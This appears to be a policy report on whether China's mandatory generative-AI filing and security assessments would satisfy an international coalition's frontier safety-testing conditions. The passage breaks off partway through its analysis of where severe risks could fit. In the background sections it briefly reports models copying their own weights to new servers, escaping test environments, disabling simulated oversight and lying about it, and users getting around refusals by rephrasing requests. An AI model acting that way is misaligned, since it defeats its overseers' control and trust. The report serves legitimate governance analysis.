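# Would China's mandatory security assessments for generative AI meet a coalition's safety-testing conditions?

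## What is being compared, and why is the answer disputed?

Before companies launch a generative AI service that can influence public opinion, China requires them to assess its security and file it with the country's internet regulator. Elsewhere, governments, researchers and AI companies have called for developers to test the most capable AI models for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. Some of them also want an international coalition that would reserve membership or benefits for states that follow common rules. The question is whether China's assessment would count as the testing that such a coalition would require.

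### Models, services and the frontier

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video using patterns learned from a very large collection of examples. Developers run the examples through the program while a training algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. They do not write the rules for producing those outputs by hand. People usually use a model through a chatbot or phone assistant, in which a company has combined the model with a chat window, content filters and other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis whose advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee, calls this combination a system. A service is a system offered to users.

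The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the regulation behind the compulsory assessment, makes much the same distinction. Article 22 counts models as "technology" and defines a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model. The duties fall on providers. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the Interim Measures do not apply to a laboratory that trains a very powerful model and keeps it in-house.

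One model can also power many products. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications and features had completed a simpler registration because they only call an already filed model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task, at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A frontier model of 2024 would be ordinary today. Most of the 1,245 services presumably run on models well below the frontier, since the duty to file depends on a service's audience and not on the model's capability.

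### Severe risks and loss of control

Severe risks are large-scale harms from AI-assisted biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, or from loss of human control over AI. For example, a capable model could give someone with no training in microbiology the laboratory instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, which they would otherwise need an expert to provide. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. It is hard to judge how much the need for materials still holds such people back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a more recent international expert consensus that AI's improving performance at tasks such as pathogen design is reducing the expertise needed for misuse.

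Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An example is a system that copies its own weights to servers its developer cannot reach and keeps running after the developer tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues describe at least one laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about where loss of control could lead. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

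The same report concluded in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That conclusion is now dated, because by August OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a handful of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked outside organisations, according to the ChinaTechNews.com article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). An escape that the developer notices and ends is not loss of control on the definition above, but these escapes happened during testing, which a rule about public services does not cover.

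### What a model outputs, and what it makes possible

Different tests of the same chatbot can reveal quite different things. A content-security review checks whether a model produces prohibited or harmful content. Under Article 4 of the Interim Measures, prohibited content includes incitement to overturn the socialist system, promotion of ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. The tester types in questions and uses only the model's written answers as evidence.

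The other tester does frontier safety testing, and wants to know what people could do with the model or what the model would do by itself. For biological risk, he might run an uplift study, comparing how far one group of people gets on a task with the model and how far another gets with only the internet. For loss of control, he might give the model tools and a goal in a simulated workplace and watch its actions. Reading only the model's text would be a poor test here. Bengio and colleagues report that when researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some of them disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

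The two kinds of test overlap. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent does well in both. But refusing a direct question is limited evidence of safety, because users can sometimes get the same material by rephrasing the request or splitting it into smaller steps. If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can also strip out its safeguards more easily. So a model could pass a content-security review and still be dangerous. A model too weak to help anybody build a weapon could also fail that review because it readily produces political content that Chinese law forbids.

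### The Chinese regulator and its rules

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Much of the CAC's work is policing what people see online. In one campaign against AI misuse, the authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors.

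TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits under the CAC and writes many of the technical standards for AI. They include the one for testing generative AI services, which is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The rules arrived in four steps:

- March 2022: rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees next, take effect. As Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains, they responded to public discontent over price discrimination by online shops and the treatment of delivery workers. They also set up a compulsory register for algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilization.
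- 15 August 2023: the Interim Measures take effect. Article 17 applies the same trigger to generative AI, and services that meet it ("public-facing services" for short) must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms.
- February 2024: TC260 publishes a technical document that tells companies what to check. It names more than 30 risks. CSET notes that some of them, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are familiar internationally, while the guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history is specific to its censored internet.
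- 1 November 2025: a national standard that grew out of that document, GB/T 45654-2025 ("the 2025 standard"), takes effect. It supports the filing work and lists 31 risks.

The criterion that triggers China's security assessment predates ChatGPT and is based on a service's public reach rather than its capability. The assessment therefore covers a modest chatbot open to the public but not a far more capable model that only its developer's staff can use.

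### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and Chinese technical writing uses it for both AI safety and AI security. Engineers who write in English usually distinguish the two, and in *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao (2026) urges Chinese computer scientists to do the same. Zhao's short definition is that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao opens with the example of the UK government, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and criminal misuse.

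Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices vary. The 2025 Chinese standard's own English title uses "security". In its translation, CSET mostly used "safety", reasoning that the text mainly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. In CSET's translation of an earlier Chinese document, *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), the translator judged "security" the better word for most of the text.

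Official usage gives *anquan* an even broader meaning. Hellström explains in *Security*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political terms, that state security in China covers political security, cultural security and social stability as well as military matters, and that it refers to protecting the Communist Party's ruling position. By that definition, a chatbot's answer about Chinese history is an *anquan* matter. A Chinese official could correctly say that the country makes its chatbots pass an *anquan* assessment, and an interpreter could accurately translate this as "safety assessment". A foreign listener might then think the assessment tests whether chatbots will help someone make biological weapons.

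Better translation would help, but it would not settle the comparison, because specialists distinguish safety from security differently even in English. Zhao puts resistance to threats, misuse and attack mainly under AI security. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. A test of whether terrorists could exploit a model would be closer to a security test for Zhao and a safety test for Bengio and colleagues, so what a test measures is a better guide than its name.

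### Coalitions with an entry condition

In this report, a coalition is a group of states that adopt common AI rules and reserve some benefits for those that follow them. A testing condition requires a state to mandate a specified kind of AI safety testing before it may join or receive the benefits. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports a similar proposal by Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a forum that would set safety standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

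Access of that kind is the most obvious reason to join, and assurance is another. A government that restrains its own developers would like to know that its rivals are restraining theirs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could give countries more confidence that others are keeping shared commitments. Members could also pool knowledge. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a statement of 22 September 2026 in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents and access to trusted evaluation for every region. They also suggested that the United Nations consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. China did not sign the statement, and neither did the United States,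 Britain, France, Japan or India.

Chinese membership is plausible. In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that China could take part in a global AI body. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compares this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already includes China. Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) notes that Washington was making tentative approaches to Beijing about AI, including a possible hotline, when OpenAI called for a US-led coalition on standards in September.

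China also has its own organisation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of that body, distinguishes two models for an international AI institution. One is a club of like-minded states that write rules for each other and accept a small membership. The other brings together as many states as possible around access and development, and accepts that they will share few values. A testing condition fits the club model, while the study treats WAICO as the broad kind. Countries may not be free to join both kinds. WAICO had 38 signatories by August 2026, and Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The same article quotes a Chinese position paper on every country's right to choose its own path in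 digital technology. That right is hard to reconcile with an entry test written by others.

The comparison covers proposed coalitions and existing instruments that could serve as models for their conditions. Possible models include the frontier safety legislation that California, New York and Illinois have advanced. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents this legislation as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

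### The dispute

China requires a review before release, which many countries do not. But it designed that review mainly to control content, whereas the coalition is worried about pathogens and runaway AI agents.

Both halves have good support. Most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed them, and only a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law. In the United States, home to several of the leading developers, an executive order of June 2026 made federal safety reviews of models opt-in, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, although they also find growing attention to weapons misuse and loss of control in non-binding guidance. Asia Society found the same priority in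 China's early rules, which required a security review before public-facing services launched but required no outside assessment of compliance with the ban on algorithmic discrimination, leaving companies to check themselves.

People who stress that China's assessments are mandatory can point out that tests for severe risks could be added to a working system, since China already has a regulator, a filing system and companies used to testing before launch. That seems right, but adding tests would not change what triggers an assessment, which is the size and influence of the audience. This is the wrong trigger by the standard of Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which asks the US Congress for mandatory "capability-based" rules, under which a developer would have to test a model because of what it can do.

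## How does a service get through the Chinese filing?

The legal basis for the whole procedure is one sentence in Article 17 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures. It refers providers of public-facing services to "relevant state provisions" for the security assessment and to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for the algorithm filing. The article contains no list of tests, no pass mark and no mention of approval.

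The older rules behind the filing add little. The 2022 rules let providers file up to ten working days after they start offering a service, which looks like simple record-keeping, notes Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The assessment rules date from 2018 and mainly concern forums, blogs, chat rooms and similar services. According to *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, a provider may do this assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and must send the report to the local internet regulator and the police before launch. The report covers matters such as who is in charge of security, how the service checks users' identities, what logs it keeps and how it deals with illegal content. It also covers a risk of "loss of control", which here refers to the service's power to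 mobilize people, not to an AI system.

Morrison Foerster, another law firm, lists Chinese rules up to September 2026 and still names the 2018 provisions as the basis for assessing AI services. So most of what makes the filing demanding today, including tests by officials before launch, comes from administrative practice and technical standards. The CAC could probably make the procedure much stricter or much laxer without any amendment to the Interim Measures.

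### Who has to file

The Interim Measures do not define "public opinion properties". Latham & Watkins looked to the 2018 provisions for guidance and found that they cover any online service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilize people to act, which could include almost everything on the internet. Ordinary chatbots and image generators clearly count. People in the industry told Bit Wise that regulators read the term broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers.

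Some activities fall outside the Interim Measures:

- **Research and development.** Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023), a commentary by a Chinese law firm, explains that the government made the exemption for work not offered to the mainland public explicit after comments on the April 2023 draft, and that it greatly eased the burden on developers.
- **Internal use.** A tool that only a company's own staff can reach is outside in principle, according to 朱 and 吕 (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide by two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda.
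- **Services for users abroad.** A Chinese company can launch overseas without filing, and Bit Wise suggests that some may do so while they wait for a result at home. Foreign services that reach mainland users are a different matter. If they break the rules, Article 20 has the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking them.

It is less clear whether the Interim Measures cover a developer that only releases a model's weights, because they do not mention this case. On a plain reading they do not, since Article 2 applies to people who use the technology to provide a content-generating service, and a developer who uploads weights to a download site provides the technology but no such service. A regulator who wanted to stretch the text could point to Article 22, which includes services provided through programming interfaces "and other means". But 朱 and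 吕 place the duty on the company that deploys the model, saying that one that installs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the mainland public under its own name will usually need the full filing.

A developer that publishes weights and also runs a chatbot has to file for the chatbot, but one that only publishes weights apparently does not have to file at all. This is a gap for a coalition worried about severe risks, because the developer cannot take the weights back if somebody later finds that the model is dangerous.

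### The two filings

Companies that have to file usually go through two procedures, which Chinese lawyers call a dual registration system. The first is the algorithm filing. The company registers itself on a CAC website and, once officials have checked these details, adds information about the algorithm and the products that use it. The Guangzhou city government's undated guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a written undertaking, a description of how the company handles algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Bit Wise's sources described this filing as relatively easy and largely a formality. Baidu made two such filings for its ERNIE model, one for the consumer app and website and one for products it sells to businesses.

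The second procedure, the large-model filing, is much harder. It generally applies to all public-facing generative AI, although Bit Wise found its exact scope unclear. The Guangzhou guide describes six steps:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and collects a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, following the form and a list of assessment points.
3. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
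4. It gives the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC. If not, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model in line with the office's feedback, and submits again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review of its own. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company restart the filing.

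The filing documents include the security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also has to describe its training data, how its algorithm works and how it moderates content. The 2025 standard sets out what the company's own assessment must measure.

The test accounts come in two kinds, one with the company's extra moderation filters switched on and one with them off, so officials can compare what a user would see with what the model produces unfiltered. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities would want the same access, and many regulators elsewhere are not entitled to it. But how much the access reveals depends on what the officials ask. The CAC had published nothing about what its tests contain when Bit Wise wrote, but all the insiders interviewed agreed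 that content security would be "front and center". Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones.

If officials dislike how a model behaves, the company fine-tunes it and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and come back. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time.

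Much of this inside testimony is old. Bit Wise interviewed several lawyers between April and June 2024 and warned that the procedure was changing constantly. The lawyers contradicted each other on some basic points, such as whether provincial offices ran tests themselves or only forwarded documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide shows that in Guangdong province, the provincial office tests first. The guide is probably the newer source, because it covers a simpler registration for apps, which Bit Wise's account leaves out. But it only gives instructions for applicants, so it doesn't show how many rounds a typical company goes through now or how demanding the officials are.

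### A shorter route for apps

Many companies build apps that send users' requests to somebody else's model and display the answers. If that model has already completed its filing, the company only needs to register its app with the local office of the CAC, and receives an "online launch number" at the end of the process. Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* gives examples from the official list for May and June 2026, including the ride-hailing company Didi's customer service agent, a language-learning dictionary and a provincial hospital's wellbeing app.

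In Guangzhou, the applicant submits much the same package as for the large-model filing but leaves out the security assessment report. Sabio, whose employer sells help with these procedures, advises companies to allow several weeks to several months and notes there is no uniform national checklist. The local office may still test the app and ask for changes.

It is not always clear which route applies. 朱 and 吕, both lawyers, say that writing prompts for a filed model, or connecting it to a company's own documents, does not normally change its status. Substantial retraining may turn it into a new model that needs its own filing. No public rule sets how much retraining requires a new filing, so they suggest considering whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have substantively changed, and who controls it. Sabio is stricter and treats almost any change to the weights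 as a likely reason for full filing. This matters for safety because fairly light retraining can change which requests a model refuses.

One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering a system in which only high-risk models would go through the full procedure. The lighter registration spares the national office some of that work, but a product's eligibility depends on whether its underlying model has already completed a filing, not on how much damage the model could do.

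### Registration or licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy describe the system in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and did not need a licence before launching a public service. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had come to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise, who quotes both, points out that a light registration system would leave companies mostly free to launch, while licensing lets the government decide which models go online and could one day help manage the risks of frontier models.

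The 2024 interviews mostly support Sheehan. Officials got access to models before launch, tested them, asked for changes and could keep them offline. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing much better than the large-model filing, so the disagreement may come partly from the two procedures having similar names. But that cannot explain all of it, because she was writing about public services, which face the harder large-model filing.

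Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Under the Guangzhou procedure, officials at two levels can send an application back. In July 2026, Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported that China had granted "regulatory approval" to seven AI services for phones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. *国家网信办：7至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (程, 2026) also includes seven phone services among the 124 that completed filing in July and August. These seem very likely to be the same seven, in which case what Caixin called approval was the filing.

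Zhang's view has some support in the legal text. One would expect a licensing law to set a deadline for decisions, list grounds for refusal and provide an appeal, and the Interim Measures do none of these. Article 23 also deals with administrative permits separately. So the large-model filing is best described as a licence in practice with the legal form of a registration. The practice is probably more important for a coalition, because it shows that a Chinese regulator can hold back a public launch. But the filing would be harder to rely on than a statutory licence, since a company or foreign partner has no published criteria to check a decision against.

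### How many services have filed

The number of filings has grown more than sixfold in a little over two years. Bit Wise gives the CAC's figure of 190 for August 2024. The later totals in the table come from 朱 and 吕 for April, 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for June, and the Cyberspace Administration of China for October. The August 2026 figures are calculated from the numbers of new filings and registrations.

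| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and features |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | no figure |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings and registrations rose sharply during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 48 new filings and 46 new registrations in January and February, and 133 and 224 in September and October. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline the filing and reduce its cost to companies, so officials may be working faster or checking less. They may also be receiving more applications, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

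Article 17 requires providers to report changes to their filings, yet the CAC's latest notice records a change for just one filed service in September and October. AI companies update their models much more often than that. Perhaps they file important new versions as new services, or perhaps most updates do not count as changes. A coalition that wanted tests on each major new model would need to know which explanation is right, because a filing for last year's version provides little information about the risks of this year's.

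### What outsiders can see

The CAC publishes a list of the services it has accepted. In 2026 it has issued notices covering two months at a time, and Sabio advises companies to check the official list for a service's exact name, the company behind it, its province and its filing number. Provincial authorities also announce their own acceptances. 北京日报's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 22 new filings in Beijing on 24 September, which brought the city's total to 319. An app must display the name and number of the model it uses. The separate algorithm registry includes the company's short explanation of how its algorithm works and what it is for.

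The CAC does not publish the applications it sends back, and outsiders cannot see the test questions, the scores or the changes that officials demanded. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a pass rate. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing, but Bit Wise warns against treating the rest as failures. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

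Foreign governments, like the public, can tell from a filing number that the CAC accepted a service, but not how well it did or whether anyone asked it about pathogens. The Chinese authorities know far more, because Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request, and to give them technical help. The article also requires assessors and inspectors to keep state and commercial secrets confidential, and forbids them to leak information or pass it on "unlawfully". That wording seems to leave room for China to share results under a formal agreement, though a foreign government could not expect an official to share them informally.

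### Penalties and enforcement

The Interim Measures set fairly mild penalties. Article 21 first refers to penalties in existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the fines and the power to terminate a service that were in the April 2023 draft. Police penalties and criminal charges remain possible where a company's conduct breaks other laws.

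Companies have a good reason to file, whatever the formal penalty is, because app stores may exclude services that lack the required permits. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) reports that one leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

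The best-documented enforcement is against content and labelling violations, not failure to file. Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated material, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* covers investigations that the CAC concluded in February 2026 over missing labels. A national campaign dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products between April and June 2025. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) presents it mainly as a campaign against face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled content. Unfiled AI products were also a main target of the campaign's first phase. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai's regulator took down about 2,700 non-compliant AI agents for six types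 of violation, which included unregistered AI services.

Failure to file was a target again in 2026, when the CAC began a four-month campaign on 30 April. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists failure to complete the large-model filing first among the problems for the opening phase. The CAC's statement on that phase, in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), reports action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. It does not separate unfiled products from those with weak filters, poisoned data or missing labels, so readers cannot tell how many companies the authorities penalised for not filing. It also says that Huawei's app store now checks whether generative AI services have filed.

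朱 and 吕 describe one anonymous filing case. A company built a question-and-answer feature on a filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered it. During a special inspection, the local regulator disagreed and told the company to complete its own filing or registration and correct the problem.

The campaign's second phase focused on content again. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that the authorities told the operators of some of China's leading chatbots, including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie, to inspect their own services and get better at blocking material harmful to minors. This fits what Bit Wise heard two years earlier, that the CAC stays in contact with AI companies after launch, much as it does with ordinary online platforms.

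## What do the Chinese tests measure?

A company that applies for the large-model filing first has to test its own model against the public criteria in the 2025 standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Most of the testing concerns what the model writes. Assessors ask it prepared questions and count how many answers contain unwanted content and how often it refuses. None of the tests measures how much the model could help somebody build a weapon, or what it would do if it could act on its own.

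Several companies that have to pass the assessment helped write it. CSET's translation lists Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations, along with universities, the national cyber emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### A recommended standard behind a compulsory filing

GB stands for *guobiao*, or "national standard", and the T marks a standard as recommended. Mandatory standards, such as GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, have no T. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese engineering research centre, reported that in July 2026 the national standards administration approved the drafting of another mandatory standard, on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). The government could presumably have made the recommended 2025 standard mandatory too, but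 it chose the weaker form.

A company seeking a filing number would need a good reason to ignore the standard, since officials can send its application back until they are satisfied. The standard's introduction states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and its scope includes use by the authorities as a reference. Its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), stated more directly that companies should assess themselves by the methods in its ninth chapter and submit the report when they file.

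Companies probably have some room to negotiate, though. Under the 2024 document, a company could use its own measures if it proved they were equally effective, and a report could conclude that the company had only "partially" met the requirements. The 2025 standard has no rules on how to write the report. CSET's translators also question how enforceable the standard's stricter provisions are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

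Chapters 4 to 6 of the standard contain the requirements, while the two appendices, which list 31 risks and the assessment methods, are "for reference". The minimum qualified rate of 90% is a requirement, but the numerical pass marks for refusals appear only in an appendix. For refusals, the main text only requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. A company could therefore follow the wording of the requirements with a different refusal test, if it could persuade the provincial office to accept one.

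### Rules for data, models and services

A large part of the 2025 standard deals with training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, it may not collect from that source. After collection, it must check the data again and then filter all of it. In the reference method, people read at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. Other rules cover copyright, consent for the use of personal information and the training of the people who label data. Companies must also combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

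Filtering training data could reduce severe risks, because a model that was never trained on the relevant virology is presumably less useful to a bioterrorist. But the standard uses "illegal and unhealthy" mainly for information that contains any of 29 of its 31 risks. An ordinary scientific paper on what makes a virus more transmissible would probably pass, because it contains none of those 29 risks.

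The rules for models cover their outputs, which most of the tests measure, and some aspects of technical security. For example, companies must use safety as one of the main measures of quality during training, and they must separate the training environment from the one that runs the service, either physically or logically (for instance, with different virtual networks).

The safeguards for a running service resemble consumer protection and online moderation. Providers must explain the service's limitations, accept complaints and employ enough monitoring staff for the service's size. They must let users opt out of having their messages used for training, ideally within four clicks. They must also detect illegal input and suspend users who keep entering it. Where a service is used in critical infrastructure, medicine or automatic control, its safeguards must match the level of risk. This is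 the closest the standard comes to stricter rules for more dangerous systems, and it depends on where people use the service, not on how capable the model is.

### The 31 risks

The risks fall into five groups. The last column gives the minimum number of questions on each risk in the reference method.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against the "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful false information | 50 |
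| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers that do not help the user | 20 |

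CSET's introduction to its translation of the May 2024 draft, which contained the same list, described the standard as primarily focused on preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET included pornography, defamation and copyright infringement in that category, along with criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The description is fair, but it may make the list sound more exclusively political than it is. Most governments object to defamation and copyright infringement, and many prohibit discrimination. The minimum number of questions is slightly higher for discrimination (450) than for the socialist-values group (400). However, the keyword lists that companies use for filtering have a higher minimum for the socialist-values group (1,600 terms) than for discrimination (900).

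### How the tests work

The reference method in the 2025 standard has three tests of a model's answers. The company writes the questions, updates them at least once a month and randomly selects some for the assessment.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum number drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
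| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For generated content, the tests measure the qualified rate of the model's own output, before any other software processes it, so a company should not be able to pass by adding a good filter to a bad model. People grade the answers to one sample of 1,000 questions, and software grades the answers to another, using keywords and classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories). Both qualified rates must reach 90%. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, including images, audio and video.

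A chatbot could do very well on the generated content test by refusing everything, but the test of questions to answer prevents this. Its topics include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. A company that makes a general chatbot therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers about Chinese politics, which is harder than blocking every question on the subject.

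Software graders make mistakes, and the pass mark leaves little room for them. In September 2026, a certification centre in Shanghai launched a public testing platform with guidance from the city's internet regulator. Its automated model test looks for illegal content, bias and factual errors, according to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026). The centre says the platform is at least 95% accurate in judging whether outputs break the rules. If that means it could misjudge one answer in 20, it could get 50 wrong in a sample of 1,000, half the number of failures the standard allows.

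### How a model can fail on one risk and still pass

The 2025 standard sets a pass mark for each test as a whole, but not for individual risks.

Suppose a company builds the smallest permitted bank for generated content, which has 2,000 questions. Fifty of them concern the promotion of terrorism, the minimum for that risk. If the company draws 1,000 questions for a test, it can expect about 25 on terrorism. The model needs a qualified rate of 90% to pass, so it can fail up to 100 questions. It could therefore fail all 25 terrorism questions and still pass with a rate of about 97.5%, if it answered the rest acceptably.

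Luck in the draw cannot change this result. Even if the company drew all 50 terrorism questions, the model would score 95%. A model that failed every question on two such risks would still be certain to pass, because it could not exceed 100 failures. If it failed every question on four, its chance of passing a single draw would be slightly better than even.

Much the same is true of the questions that a model must refuse. The smallest permitted bank has 500 questions, with at least 20 on terrorism. A draw of 300 would contain about 12 of those 20, and the pass mark allows 15 wrong answers. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would pass with a refusal rate of 96%. The same model would fail if the draw contained 16 or more of the 20 terrorism questions, which would happen about once in twenty draws.

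These calculations assume that:

- the company uses the smallest banks, draws and numbers of questions per risk in the reference method;
- it draws at random, without setting aside a fixed share for each risk;
- each question belongs to one risk only;
- the model makes almost no mistakes on anything else.

A company can easily do better than this. The minimum numbers for all 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the company has to write at least 870 more, on subjects it may choose. If it wrote 300 questions on terrorism, it would draw about 150 of them on average, and a model that failed all of those would fail the test.

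The calculations also apply only to the company's own assessment, and officials then run their own undisclosed tests. The provincial office is very unlikely to accept a chatbot that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system, whatever its overall score. The missing pass marks are more likely to matter for risks that officials do not test thoroughly, which may include weapons.

### Where severe risks could come in

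Weapons, malware and loss of control do not appear among the 31 risks in the 2025 standard. Some of the broader entries could still catch a dangerous answer. Suppose a user asks how to grow a lethal bacterium and receives a correct laboratory protocol in neutral language. An assessor could consider four entries:

- Promotion of terrorism or extremism. The protocol doesn't praise or encourage anything, so it only fits if the assessor interprets "promotion" generously.
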